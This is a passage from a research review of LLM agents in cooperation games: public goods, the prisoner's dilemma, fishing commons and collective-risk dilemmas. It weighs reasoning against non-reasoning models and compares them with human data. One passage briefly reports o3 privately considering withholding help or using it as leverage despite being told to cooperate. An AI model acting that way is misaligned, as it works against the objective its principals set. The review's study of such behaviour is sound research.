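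Research on longer histories also suggests that the content of the records affects cooperation. In *The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), pairs and trios of open-weight agents played against the same partners for up to 500 rounds. In 18 of 28 combinations of model and game, cooperation fell as the visible history grew. For GPT-OSS-20B in the prisoner's dilemma, it fell from 92 per cent with two visible rounds to 21 per cent with 80. Liu and colleagues then kept 80 rounds in the prompt for the trust game but replaced 78 of them with invented mutual cooperation. Cooperation largely recovered, so length alone had not caused the decline. The histories were plain lists of direct dealings, so the experiment does not test how models handle branching histories of strangers.

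Tewolde offers another explanation, which is that the agents had no way to agree on how to interpret a record. The gossip experiment with one-bit messages showed that an agreed meaning can matter a lot, and the models that Wei and colleagues tested changed their verdicts when the prompt explained the purpose of a norm. Adding a sentence that states a norm, such as standing, to the *CoopEval* prompt would test this explanation directly.

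### What a donor-game score says about indirect reciprocity

A population can score high in a donor game because donors reward recipients with good records or because they give generously to everyone. The total score doesn't show which is happening in a population of copies of one generous model, because nearly every recipient has a good record. Only rewarding good records counts as indirect reciprocity and protects the population against free riders. Claude's later strategies in Vallinder and Hughes's experiment do tie gifts to the recipient's record, but the evidence for this is the text of the strategies, not the resources the agents accumulated.

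Low scores are ambiguous too. In *CoopEval*, the same six models with the same simple records scored 0.67 in the trust game and 0.04 in the traveller's dilemma, so a single game cannot measure a model's general capacity for indirect reciprocity. Zhu and colleagues' agents cooperated far more with gossip, but recipients in that study gained five times what the helper gave up, instead of twice, and all agents in a population used the same model.

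*CoopEval* also has no condition in which partners change and the records are hidden. Its baseline is a single round, so the reputation condition adds both later rounds and a record of past play, and both may have contributed to the rise from 0.10 to 0.41 in the prisoner's dilemma. To attribute cooperation to indirect reciprocity, an experimenter would have to hide the records, or swap them between players, and see whether cooperation falls.

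## A public goods game with punishment, and the dispute over reasoning models

Without a mechanism to support cooperation, nearly all of Tewolde and colleagues' models defected, with or without reasoning. A year earlier, reasoning had seemed to cause free riding. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had groups of agents play a public goods game in which they could reward or punish each other. Every reasoning model gave less on average than any of the non-reasoning models, and one reasoning model stopped giving almost entirely.

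### A choice between two groups

Each run lasts 15 rounds and has seven agents, all using the same model. At the start of every round, each agent joins a group whose members can sanction each other or one whose members cannot. It then receives 20 tokens and decides how many to contribute to its group's pool. The program multiplies the pool by 1.6 and shares it equally among the group's members.

Every agent then gets another 20 tokens. Agents in the sanctioning group can spend theirs to reward or punish other members. Each token spent on a reward gives the recipient one token, and each token spent on punishment takes three away. Agents keep whatever they do not spend.

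If all seven agents join the same group and give everything, the pool of 140 tokens becomes 224 and each share is 32. With the second 20 tokens, each agent ends the round with 52. If nobody gives anything, each ends with 40. If six give everything and one gives nothing, the free rider ends with 67.4 and the others with 47.4, before any sanctions.

The size of the dilemma depends on how many agents choose the same group. A token contributed to a pool shared by N members returns 1.6/N to the contributor, which is 0.23 in a group of seven and 0.8 in a group of two. An agent alone in its group gets back 1.6 tokens for each token it gives. It ends with 52 if it gives everything and 40 if it gives nothing, so it faces no dilemma, and giving nothing is a mistake rather than free riding. The agent may not know that it is alone, because the contribution prompt names its group but does not say how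 many others have just joined.

Agents see their own last five rounds, including their earlier reasoning, and anonymous records of what everyone else did. The program reshuffles the identity numbers every round, so no agent can build a reputation or reciprocate toward a particular partner.

### What the models gave

The table shows average results per round. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues count an agent as a free rider in any round where it gives five tokens or fewer.

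| Model | Runs | Tokens given, out of 20 | Chose the sanctioning group | Free riders | Earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5 | 18.7 | 100% | 0% | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 5 | 14.9 | 59% | 0% | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 5 | 14.3 | 98% | 0% | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 5 | 13.7 | 98% | 0% | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 1 | 12.6 | 70% | 30% | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 5 | 11.1 | 100% | 0% | 41.5 |
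| o3-mini, low effort | 5 | 9.3 | 43% | 7% | 43.7 |
| o1-preview | 1 | 9.2 | 48% | 51% | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5 | 5.4 | 28% | 69% | 39.8 |

The last five rows are reasoning models. The design follows an experiment by Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach, published in 2006, in which people gave 18.3 tokens on average and 93 per cent were in the sanctioning group by the end.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues describe four patterns over time. The four models without reasoning became more cooperative. The o1-mini agents left the sanctioning group and stopped contributing. At low and medium effort, o3-mini agents kept giving about 10 tokens whatever happened. The o1-preview and high-effort o3-mini agents swung between giving and withholding. Each had only one run because of the cost, so another run might have looked quite different.

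The evidence that reasoning reduces cooperation is weaker than it looks, because the five rows cover only three models, all from OpenAI, and three of the rows are the same model at different effort settings. Across those settings, contributions rose with effort, from 9.3 to 11.1 to 12.6 tokens. This is the only comparison in the experiment that varies the amount of reasoning within the same model, and its result runs against the paper's title. It is also weak evidence, since the highest figure comes from a single run, in which agents free rode in 30 per cent of cases.

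Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also say that the models without reasoning earned more, but one of them, GPT-4o Mini, earned less than o1-preview and less than o3-mini at low effort.

To check whether the results depended on the payoffs, they reran the game with other settings for Llama and o1-mini, once per setting. Llama gave between 86 and 95 per cent of its endowment every time. With a multiplier of 2.5 instead of 1.6, o1-mini gave only 1.4 tokens, although each token now returned more to the agent that gave it. In a group of two, that return is 1.25 tokens, so there is no dilemma. In another run, a friendlier prompt described the game as a community project whose success depended on collaboration. This test was meant to show that wording matters little, but the share of free riders among o1-mini agents fell substantially, from 69 to 46 per cent.

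### Rewards in place of punishment

All the models spent more on rewards than on punishment. For each reward, GPT-4o gave almost no punishments, Llama gave 0.06 and high-effort o3-mini gave 0.88. People in the 2006 experiment gave 1.66.

Rewards do little against free riders in this game. Six contributors who reward each other equally get back exactly what they spend, so a free rider stays 20 tokens ahead of them. Rewards may still tempt the free rider to contribute, but giving 20 tokens in a group of seven costs it 15.4 after its share of the pool, so each of the other six would have to promise it three tokens. Punishment requires only one token from each of the six to take away 18, which is more than the free rider gained by withholding.

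But each token spent on punishment removes four from the group in total. If nobody punished, average earnings would be 40 tokens plus 0.6 for every token given, so high-effort o3-mini agents would have earned 47.5 tokens per round. They earned 37.0, less than the 40 they would have earned if nobody had given or punished. The 10.5-token loss from punishment corresponds to each agent spending between two and three tokens per round on it. GPT-4o gave less than the other models without reasoning and still earned the most, because its agents hardly ever punished.

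The threat of punishment probably did not keep Llama's contributions high. Llama still gave 18.8 tokens when each punishment token removed one token instead of three, and 18.5 when punishing cost three times as much. Removing punishment altogether would be a stronger test. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reports that, at every model size, agents in a public goods game gave slightly less when they could punish than when they could not. Agents punished in one round were also no more likely to punish in the next, whereas people often retaliate.

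### Spontaneous giving and calculated greed

The other main evidence that reasoning lowers cooperation comes from Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*. They borrowed the idea from a disputed finding that people who decide quickly in a public goods game are more likely to contribute than those who take their time.

Li and Shirado first had GPT-4o play a single round in a group of four, where contributions double and everyone shares them equally. It contributed in 96 of 100 trials. When they made the model work through five or six steps before deciding, its contribution rate fell by about 60 per cent. With fifteen steps, the rate was 33 per cent. Asking the model to reconsider its first answer reduced contributions by a similar amount.

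GPT-4o wrote the steps itself, and they were not always neutral. In one trial with five steps, the model was to clarify the objective, work out the consequences of contributing and of withholding, compare them, and finally "consider uncertainty and ensure self-interest". Such a list gives the model a goal as well as extra time to think. A fairer control would use equally long lists of steps that favour neither choice.

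Next, Li and Shirado compared three pairs of models from the same companies, again in single-round games with 100 trials each. The second model in each pair reasons before answering.

| Pair | Cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma | Contributed in the public goods game |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | 95% and 16% | 96% and 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash Thinking | 96% and 3% | 100% and 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 3% and 0% | 23% and 0% |

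Cooperation drops sharply in the OpenAI and Google pairs. DeepSeek-V3 hardly cooperated even without reasoning, so a model does not need to reason to defect. But it gave 14 of its 20 tokens in Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' repeated game, where other agents could reward it.

Reasoning models also enforced norms less in two of the three families. When a player had treated a third party badly, GPT-4o paid to punish that player in 98 per cent of trials and o1 in 59 per cent. DeepSeek-R1, however, punished more than V3 in this game.

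A selfish player has no reason to contribute in a single round, however clever it is, so a repeated game is the more telling test. Li and Shirado formed groups of four from every mix of GPT-4o and o1 and ran each mix 100 times for ten rounds, telling the agents only that future interactions were uncertain. The all-GPT-4o groups kept contributing and earned 3,932 points on average, while the all-o1 groups contributed about 20 per cent of the time and earned 740.

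In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free riding on it. Their contributions converged over time, as GPT-4o gave less and o1 gave more. In groups with two of each model, contributions started at 57.5 per cent and ended below half. In groups of four o1 copies, contributions stayed low and each copy missed out on most of its possible earnings, which counts against reading o1's low contributions as a sensible response to not knowing whether there would be another round.

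### Models that cooperate when it pays

Other experiments suggest that reasoning makes cooperation depend more on incentives. In Zhu and colleagues' gossip game, the two real reasoning models rarely helped unless a good reputation could benefit them. When the models in Tewolde and colleagues' *CoopEval* played without a mechanism, hardly any of their answers appealed to trust or the common good, and the few that did came from the reasoning version of Gemini.

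Companies have since replaced all the models in Guzman Piedrahita's and Li and Shirado's experiments. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (de Melo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared three older models (Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o) with three newer reasoning models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2). Each model played 20 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against a scripted partner, which followed a fixed rule written by the experimenter.

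The newer models cooperated at least as much overall as the older ones, with averages between 52 and 57 per cent, compared with 43 to 57 per cent for the older models. The newer models cooperated 91 per cent of the time with a generous partner and 18 per cent with an extortionist, a strategy that cooperates just often enough to keep the other player cooperating while it takes the larger share.

De Melo and colleagues also changed the payoffs to create a harmony game, in which cooperating is the best move whatever the partner does. Anyone who understands the game always cooperates. The newer models did so every time, but the older ones only about 60 per cent of the time. Some of the older models' choices in real dilemmas may therefore come more from habit than from concern for others, which would also help to explain why a few reasoning steps changed GPT-4o's behaviour so much.

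The newer models made different choices after reasoning about the last round, when a selfish player defects. With a generous partner, Claude Sonnet 4.6 always cooperated and GPT-5.2 always defected. Gemini 3 always cooperated if the partner had a good reputation and sometimes defected if not. If reasoning by itself produced selfishness, all three should have defected.

As de Melo and colleagues point out, their two sets of models also differ in size, training data and safety training. The newer models even outperformed the older ones in the harmony game when they had less room to reason. The procedure also differed, since the newer models had to explain every decision and the older ones did not in the main runs.

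### Reasoning models in a fishing commons

The clearest results in favour of reasoning come from a different kind of dilemma, in which agents take from a shared stock instead of contributing to a pool. In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) had five agents share a resource such as a lake of fish. Most models soon depleted it, and even the best model sustained it in fewer than 54 per cent of runs.

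Van Erven and colleagues reran the original experiments and added newer models such as DeepSeek-R1. They largely confirmed the original results and found that reasoning models did better than general-purpose models of similar size. Silverio, Chezan and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *Reproducibility Study* that a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (trained on its output) could keep the lake in balance.

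Fishing sustainably takes some arithmetic. Suppose the lake holds at most 100 fish and whatever is left after the harvest doubles. Five agents can then take ten fish each every month. If one takes 20 while the others take ten, 40 fish remain and grow to 80. To refill the lake, the five must take 20 fewer fish between them the next month, or four fewer each. The greedy agent is still six fish ahead, so the agents do face a dilemma. But an agent that miscalculates can also ruin the lake without meaning to. Reasoning can prevent such mistakes even if it doesn't make an agent less selfish.

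Silverio and colleagues' results support this explanation. In the original experiment, models fished more sustainably when the prompt warned that the stock would shrink if everyone took more than a certain amount. Silverio and colleagues found that the improvement came mainly from the number in the prompt, not from the principle of considering what happens if everyone does the same.

Being good at the arithmetic doesn't guarantee that a model's groups will sustain a shared resource. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) compares how well eleven models answer questions about such a resource with how long their groups sustain it. GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 did well on both measures. The reasoning model o4-mini answered several kinds of question almost perfectly, but its groups did not sustain the resource as long.

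### The same model with reasoning on and off

Comparing different models can never isolate the effect of reasoning. Some experiments come closer by switching it on and off in one model.

Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, found that reasoning made almost no difference to cooperation. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5 per cent of the time without thinking and 26.5 per cent with it, and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated about 39 to 40 per cent either way. A model's developer predicted its cooperation better than its ability to reason did. The set-up also matters a great deal. Gemini 2.0 Flash cooperated in 96 per cent of Li and Shirado's prisoner's dilemmas, but only 8 per cent of the time in Affonso's set of repeated dilemmas with neutral labels and a known end. That gap is wider than the one Li and Shirado found between GPT-4o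 and o1 in the prisoner's dilemma.

Liu and colleagues did find large effects in their long repeated games. In the trials with 80 visible rounds, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated every time when it answered directly and 6.9 per cent of the time when it had to write out its reasoning. This is an extreme case, because they report the game in which each model's cooperation fell most. The written reasoning often listed past defections, which made retaliation easier to justify.

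They then trained a small model, Mistral-7B, on examples of reasoning about long-term consequences in the public goods game. With 80 rounds visible, its cooperation rose by 15 to 79 percentage points across four games, three of which were not in the training data. They selected the examples for their style of reasoning, not for the final choice, but 98 per cent ended in cooperation, so the model may partly have learned to cooperate by imitation. Still, the experiment shows that a model can reason at length and cooperate.

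Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, tested eight recent models with and without extended reasoning. The agents in each group shared a fishery and could pass laws by majority vote. In the harshest version, the lake's capacity shrinks until it can supply only 28 fish a round. Each of the five agents needs seven, so the lake can feed only four of them. The number of groups that lasted all 12 rounds without anyone starving rose from one in 40 without extended reasoning to 11 in 40 with it.

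All 11 succeeded by expelling members. Reasoning made agents more likely to propose and to pass expulsion laws. Whether that counts as more cooperation depends on the measure. The groups that reasoned survived more often, but on average only 0.8 of their five original members remained at the end, compared with 0.45 without reasoning. Giving groups a treasury of 100 units at the start raised the number of successes just as much, and ten of those groups kept all five members.

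### The goals in the prompts

The experiments also differed in the goals they gave the models. Zhu and colleagues described their agents as self-interested and far-sighted, Tewolde and colleagues told theirs to maximise their own points, and Liu and colleagues asked for the highest long-term reward. Curvo and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, say that agents in the fishing commons have to balance their own consumption and survival against sustaining the resource. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues deliberately stated no goal.

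Their prompt still contains strong hints to maximise payoff. It shows the agent its cumulative payoff, lists its rank in earlier rounds and asks it to reason deeply about the best strategy. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues used GPT-4o to sort the agents' explanations, and it found payoff maximisation in about 94 per cent of the reasons for choosing a group, both among the cooperative models and for o1-mini. So the models seem to have pursued much the same goal by different means.

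Some of the cooperative reasoning was wrong. One Llama agent gave all 20 tokens to increase the project's earnings "and, by extension, my own payoff", although in a full group it got back less than a quarter of each token. Its hope that the others would reward it was a better argument. An o1-mini agent noted that nobody could punish it in the sanction-free group and gave nothing. That was correct for a single round if the group had other members, but the agent ignored how they might respond later.

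The difference in goals can explain part of the dispute. A prompt that tells models to maximise their own points gives them little reason to be generous, so models with and without reasoning look alike in a single round. GPT-4o is an exception and still cooperated about half the time in *CoopEval*. In the fishery, an agent needs the stock to last, so reasoning about its own interest also gives it a reason to fish less. But goals cannot explain Liu and colleagues' results, because they kept the instruction to seek long-term reward when they removed the reasoning.

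In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), agents were instructed to cooperate, shared an objective and could help each other at no cost. But o3 still considered withholding help or using it as leverage in 39.3 per cent of its private thoughts. The figure was zero for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is also a reasoning model.

Rehm tested the effect of instructions more directly. He showed agents the same law, which would expel one of them, and changed only a short note in the prompt. Some notes appealed to duty to the community or to self-interest, and others gave facts about the consequences. Depending on the note, agents voted for their own expulsion between 2.5 and 91 per cent of the time.

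Researchers could run a similar test with the public goods game, using one model with its reasoning switched on and off. They would tell it to maximise its own tokens, tell it to maximise the group's tokens, or give it no goal. If reasoning mainly helps a model pursue its goal, turning reasoning on should raise contributions when the goal is the group's total, and lower them when the goal is the model's own total and the last round is known. If reasoning makes models selfish, turning it on should lower contributions under both goals.

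## Groups of language models compared with groups of people

The experiments on reasoning mostly compare one model with another, while other studies compare groups of models with groups of people. In public goods games, groups of models would match the human pattern if they contributed about half their endowment in the first round and less as the game went on. The first round shows only how much players contribute before they have seen what the others do. Whether models resemble people in later rounds depends on how the players react to each other.

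### Margins published before the first run

In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026), four copies of the same model played ten rounds of a public goods game. The endowment of 20 points a round and the return on contributions were the same as in Fehr and Gächter's experiment. The study tested twelve open-weight models, all small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest models of 2026. Eleven of the twelve completed 30 runs each.

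The human targets were 50 per cent of the endowment in round 1 and 15 per cent in round 10. To match people, the whole 90 per cent confidence interval around a model's average had to lie within 10 percentage points of the target. Bin Tareaf's rule is stricter than looking for a significant difference, because noise can easily hide such a difference but makes a match harder under this rule by widening the interval. The margins went online about three hours before the first run, so the results could not influence them.

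| Model | Contribution in round 1 | Contribution in round 10 | Matches people in round 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (target) | 50% | 15% | |
| Qwen3-32B | 15% | 0% | No |
| Qwen3-14B | 50% | 50% | Yes |
| Qwen3-8B | 100% | 100% | No |
| Qwen3-4B | 100% | 100% | No |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 57% | 79% | Yes |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40% | 48% | Yes |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 50% | 89% | Yes |
| Gemma 2 9B | 50% | 99% | Yes |
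| Phi-3 Mini | 53% | 79% | Yes |
| Mistral 7B | 54% | 78% | Yes |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55% | 97% | Yes |

Eight of the eleven models matched people in round 1, but none did in round 10. Seven models ended higher than they began, three stayed level, and only Qwen3-32B declined. Because Qwen3-32B started far below people, no model reproduced both the human starting level and the human decline.

Contributions can decline under the rules of this game. When Bin Tareaf replaced the models with simple programmed players that base their contributions on what others give, contributions fell from 48 to 7 per cent, or by about a fifth per round.

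Matching people in round 1 is also easy. Half the endowment is the middle of the range, and Qwen3-14B averaged exactly that in every run. Agents that picked a whole number from 0 to 20 at random would also average 50 per cent, and with 30 runs they would pass the test more than nine times in ten. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where an agent has no middle option, none of the twelve models had an average cooperation rate within the human range of 20 to 50 per cent.

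### Punishment that lowers contributions

In a second version of the game, agents could give up one point to take three away from another agent. This option usually raises contributions among people. Bin Tareaf could compare the two versions for nine models. In four of them, the option significantly lowered final contributions, by up to 53 percentage points.

Contributions fell furthest in the models that spent most on punishment. Across eleven models, Spearman's rank correlation between spending on punishment and change in contributions was −0.84, where −1 would mean that ranking the models by one gives the exact reverse of ranking them by the other. Two models, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-8B, never bought punishment, and their contributions did not change.

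Bin Tareaf concludes that agents respond to punishment in the opposite way from people. The correlation between punishment and contributions fits this conclusion, but it could also arise because agents punish more when contributions are already falling. An experimenter could separate these explanations by having the program punish agents at a fixed rate, whatever they contribute.

The comparison with people has another weakness. Without punishment, people's contributions end near 15 per cent, but those of four of the models ended at 97 per cent or more, so punishment had almost no room to raise them.

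*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* largely avoids this problem. Six sizes of the model Qwen 2.5 played the same game, and without punishment their final contributions were 8.0 to 15.6 tokens out of 20. Adding punishment lowered the final contribution by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens, depending on model size. In the human experiments used for comparison, adding punishment raised it by about 12 tokens, from 3.0 to 15.2.

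One possible reason is that agents punished the wrong players. At three of the six model sizes, agents who contributed more received more punishment, which gives them a reason to contribute less. But agents running on the largest model mostly punished low contributors, and their final contributions still fell slightly. Calling the punishment a "deduction", a "fee" or "points" did not consistently improve results. The amount of punishment is uncertain because the program recorded unreadable answers as zero.

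### Agents that keep to one level

The title of *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* refers to a theory of how far ahead players think. A level-0 player ignores the others, and a player at any higher level makes the best reply to players one level below. In one game, everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins. A level-0 player might pick 50, a level-1 player would then pick 33, and a level-2 player 22. People spread over several levels and average about 37, whereas each size of Qwen 2.5 clustered at one or two numbers.

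According to the paper, a model picks a level of cooperation based on the type of game and then keeps it, without revising its view of the other players. The evidence from the public goods game covers 360 combinations of model size, temperature, numerical precision, training and wording. People's contributions fell by 0.91 tokens per round. The models' contributions rose on average at every model size, by 0.13 to 0.24 tokens per round. They fell in some combinations, but by at most 0.63 tokens per round.

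The largest model, with 32 billion parameters, gave 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when the game had no fixed end than when it had ten rounds. But when the prompt announced the final round, the model kept giving its usual amount at all but one of the temperatures tested.

This model also seemed to have learned how people respond to each other's contributions. When told how much the others would give on average, it gave 0.47 to 0.70 tokens more for each one-token increase in that average, close to the 0.5 to 0.7 typical of people who contribute if others do. The paper concludes that the model has a human-like rule but does not use it to adjust its contributions from round to round.

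Contributions that stay flat across rounds can come from a rule with a large fixed amount as well as from agents failing to respond to what others gave. Suppose every agent gives 4 tokens plus 0.6 times the others' average contribution in the last round. If they all start at 10, they will give 10 in every round, even though they are all following the rule. Without the fixed 4 tokens, their contributions would fall from 10 to 6 and then to 3.6. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would have to predict each round's contributions from the agents' own stated rule and compare the predictions with what the agents gave.

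### A human-looking average from agents unlike people

Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues had data on individual people for *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026). They used LLM agents to repeat a large human experiment in which players on a network play the prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours. One network was a regular grid of 625 players with four neighbours each, and the other had 604 players with between 2 and 16 neighbours. In each round, a player makes a single choice of green (cooperate) or brown (defect) that applies to all its neighbours. The prompt told the agents that their neighbours were human.

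Nine open-weight models produced very different levels of cooperation on the grid. Llama 4 came closest to the human average, and Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues used it for the rest of the study. As with people, cooperation among its agents fell over the early rounds and then levelled off, and the type of network made little difference. However, some of this agreement comes from their choosing the model, out of nine, that best matched the human average.

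The agents varied much less than the people in how often they cooperated. On the grid, people cooperated in 37 per cent of rounds on average, with a standard deviation of 17 percentage points between individuals. The agents averaged 29 per cent, with a standard deviation of 7 percentage points.

To compare whole populations, Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues ranked the people and the agents separately from least to most cooperative, then measured the average gap in cooperation between those at the same rank. On the second network, the gap between the people and the Llama 4 agents was 9.1 percentage points. They also simulated a population in which everyone cooperates with the same probability each round, set to the human average. The gap between this simulated population and the people was 7.4 points, so on this measure it resembled the people more than the Llama 4 agents did.

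The agents also reacted to their neighbours differently from people. After cooperating, agents on the grid had a chance of cooperating again that differed from the human figure by about 39 percentage points, averaged across levels of cooperation among their neighbours. After defecting, they responded to more cooperative neighbours in the opposite direction from people.

Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues also replaced some agents with players who chose at random and cooperated half the time. They highlight the version with 20 per cent random players, which followed the rises and falls of the human curve better but was slightly further from it overall. Their supplement shows that the typical error was smallest with 60 per cent random players, at 4.9 percentage points, compared with 9.8 for language models alone. The random players reduced the error by raising an average cooperation rate that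 had been too low.

### Contributing when there is nothing to prevent

The public goods and network experiments used older or smaller models. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) tested five commercial and open models from 2025 and 2026 in a collective-risk dilemma, a game that biologists devised to study climate negotiations. Six players start with 40 units each. The game lasts ten rounds, and in every round a player contributes nothing, 2 units or 4 units to a common fund. If the fund holds at least 120 units at the end, everyone keeps what they have left. If it falls short, a catastrophe destroys everyone's remaining units with probability p.

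An equal share of the target is 20 units, which leaves each player with 20. If nobody contributes, each player keeps 40(1 − p) on average. The group is therefore better off reaching the target only if p is above one half. In the original experiment, human groups reached it in half of the games when the risk was 90 per cent and in none when it was 10 per cent.

Four of the five models contributed about 20 units per agent at every positive risk level. Four also contributed when the risk was zero and contributing could not help anyone. In a separate test, most contributions at zero risk nearly disappeared when the prompt said that only the agent's own cash payoff mattered. The table gives the average units contributed per agent. The last two columns count only units contributed after the outcome was settled, by agents playing with five scripted partners who always gave 0 or always gave 4.

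| Model | Zero risk | Zero risk, own payoff stated as goal | Wasted beside partners giving 0 | Wasted beside partners giving 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 1.4 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 4.8 | 12.1 | 8.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 36.7 | 11.1 | 16.2 |

Even with the stated goal, most models did not adjust their contributions much to the size of the risk. At a 10 per cent risk, Claude and Gemini still gave about 20 units, and only GPT-5.6 Luna gave much less than it did at 90 per cent. Luna, Claude and Gemini usually answered correctly when asked in separate calls which strategy paid more at a given risk, but they contributed the same amount anyway.

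The games with scripted partners show why groups of identical copies are a poor test. Five partners who always give 4 reach the target by round 6 on their own, and five who always give 0 make it impossible to reach, so in both cases the best response is to give nothing. Other scripted partners give 2 every round or copy the group's average. The models played only 186 of the 1,000 games with scripted partners perfectly, and in all 186 the best response was the equal share, which they tended to give anyway.

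An agent that does not know its partners are scripted may have good reason to contribute early on, while it learns how they behave. Qwen3-235B and Grok 4.20 kept contributing after the outcome was settled, when that reason no longer applied. Arithmetic errors may explain some of these late contributions, because the prompt listed past contributions without adding them up.

The paper's title is a slight overstatement, since the models did react to their partners. Luna, for example, gave 8.5 units with partners who gave nothing and 4.5 with partners who gave the maximum. For four of the models, the type of partner explained 69 to 92 per cent of the variation in contributions across games with partners who gave a fixed amount. Risk, alone or through its interaction with the type of partner, explained at most 5 per cent. For a player who always chose the best response, risk would have explained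 half of the variation.

### Why a matching average is weak evidence

Many different processes can produce the same average. Gao and Raffo (2026), in *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, give an example from a small study of five open models. People cooperated in 56.1 per cent of rounds with a fixed partner and 28.5 per cent with changing partners. The model Phi Mini MoE cooperated in 28 per cent with a fixed partner and 50 per cent with changing partners. The averages over the two conditions are similar, at 42 per cent for people and 39 per cent for the model, but people cooperated less with changing partners and the model cooperated more.

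Patterns over time can mislead in the same way. In the collective-risk game, Qwen3-235B's agents usually gave 2 units a round and then nothing in the last, much as people give less towards the end. But they gave nothing just as often whether or not their last contribution was needed to reach the target. Bin Tareaf changed the prisoner's dilemma so that cooperating earned more points in every round, whatever the partner did. Qwen3-32B always cooperated in the first nine rounds but defected in 32 per cent of final rounds. These defections only lost points, so backward induction, the usual explanation for defecting in the last round, does not account for them. The model may have been repeating a pattern from its training text.

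Bin Tareaf initially misinterpreted the results of another game, in which pairs of agents proposed names from a list of ten. Several models agreed on a name from the first interaction, apparently without negotiation. All the agents had seen the list in the same order. When each agent got its own shuffled list, five of these models still settled on a shared name, but they needed 75 to 129 interactions instead of 50, the earliest point at which the program could register agreement.

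Researchers often rely on even weaker evidence than a matching average. *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (2026) cites a review of 35 papers on social simulation with language models, in 22 of which the main test was whether the simulation seemed believable.

A better test is whether the same change in the rules changes cooperation in the same direction and by a similar amount in models and people. Experimenters can add punishment, replace fixed partners with changing ones, or raise the risk of a catastrophe. They should compare individuals as well as groups. Any match should also hold under changes that carry no information, such as the order in which the actions are listed. Reversing the order of the two actions lowered Qwen3-14B's cooperation in Bin Tareaf's prisoner's dilemma by 58 percentage points.

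### When people are the right standard

People are the right standard when the models stand in for people. A researcher who wants to know whether fines would increase contributions to a village well needs agents that respond to fines as villagers do. The results of these public goods games suggest that simulations with these models would get the direction of the effect wrong. The researcher also needs to compare the models with the right people. Bin Tareaf's targets come mostly from students in Europe, North America and Israel, and punishment has different effects in different places, as the Southern European experiment on punishing contributors showed.

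An agent that acts for a user does not need to behave like a person. In the last round of Bin Tareaf's public goods game, members of a group earn 21.8 points each if they all give 3 of their 20 points, as people do, and 32 each if they give everything. The Gemma and Llama agents failed the test for human-like behavior but earned close to the maximum. *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (2026) notes that people's contributions decline, but still counts a model as successful if it contributes instead of hoarding.

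Cooperating more than people do is not always better, so Huynh and colleagues compare the models' payoffs with the highest a group could achieve. At a risk of 90 per cent, the Gemini groups reached the target every time and kept 20 units each, which is the best possible result and better than that of the human groups. At a risk of 10 per cent, they again kept 20 units each, but giving nothing would have left them with an expected 36. Grok's groups also reached the target in every game, but they contributed so much that they kept only 5 units each on average, compared with a possible 25.5.

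A group's payoff doesn't show whether an agent would protect its user from free riders. An agent that gives everything in every round does as well as possible among copies of itself, but any free rider can exploit it. Researchers can test for this directly by pairing the agent with scripted partners, which requires no human data.

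## Large and mixed populations

Most experiments with groups of language models use a dozen agents or fewer, all copies of one model. Agents acting for real users could meet in far larger numbers, and their users would choose different models. Calling a model for every decision makes such groups expensive to study, since a 20-round game with 256 players takes 5,120 calls.

### Strategies written as programs

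Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, avoid calling models during play by asking each one for a complete strategy in advance. The model reads the rules, describes a strategy in words and then turns it into a short program that reads the history of the game and returns "cooperate" or "defect". The programs then play each other in groups of 4 to 256.

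The first version of the study, from February 2026, covers Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5 Mini, DeepSeek R1, Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B. Each model wrote 512 programs when told to be "collective" and 512 when told to be "exploitative". A later revision covers Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini, and compares collective with selfish instructions.

The programs play three games of 20 rounds each. In each round of the public goods game, a player either keeps one unit or contributes it to a pool, which then doubles. Everyone earns 2 units if all contribute and 1 if nobody does.

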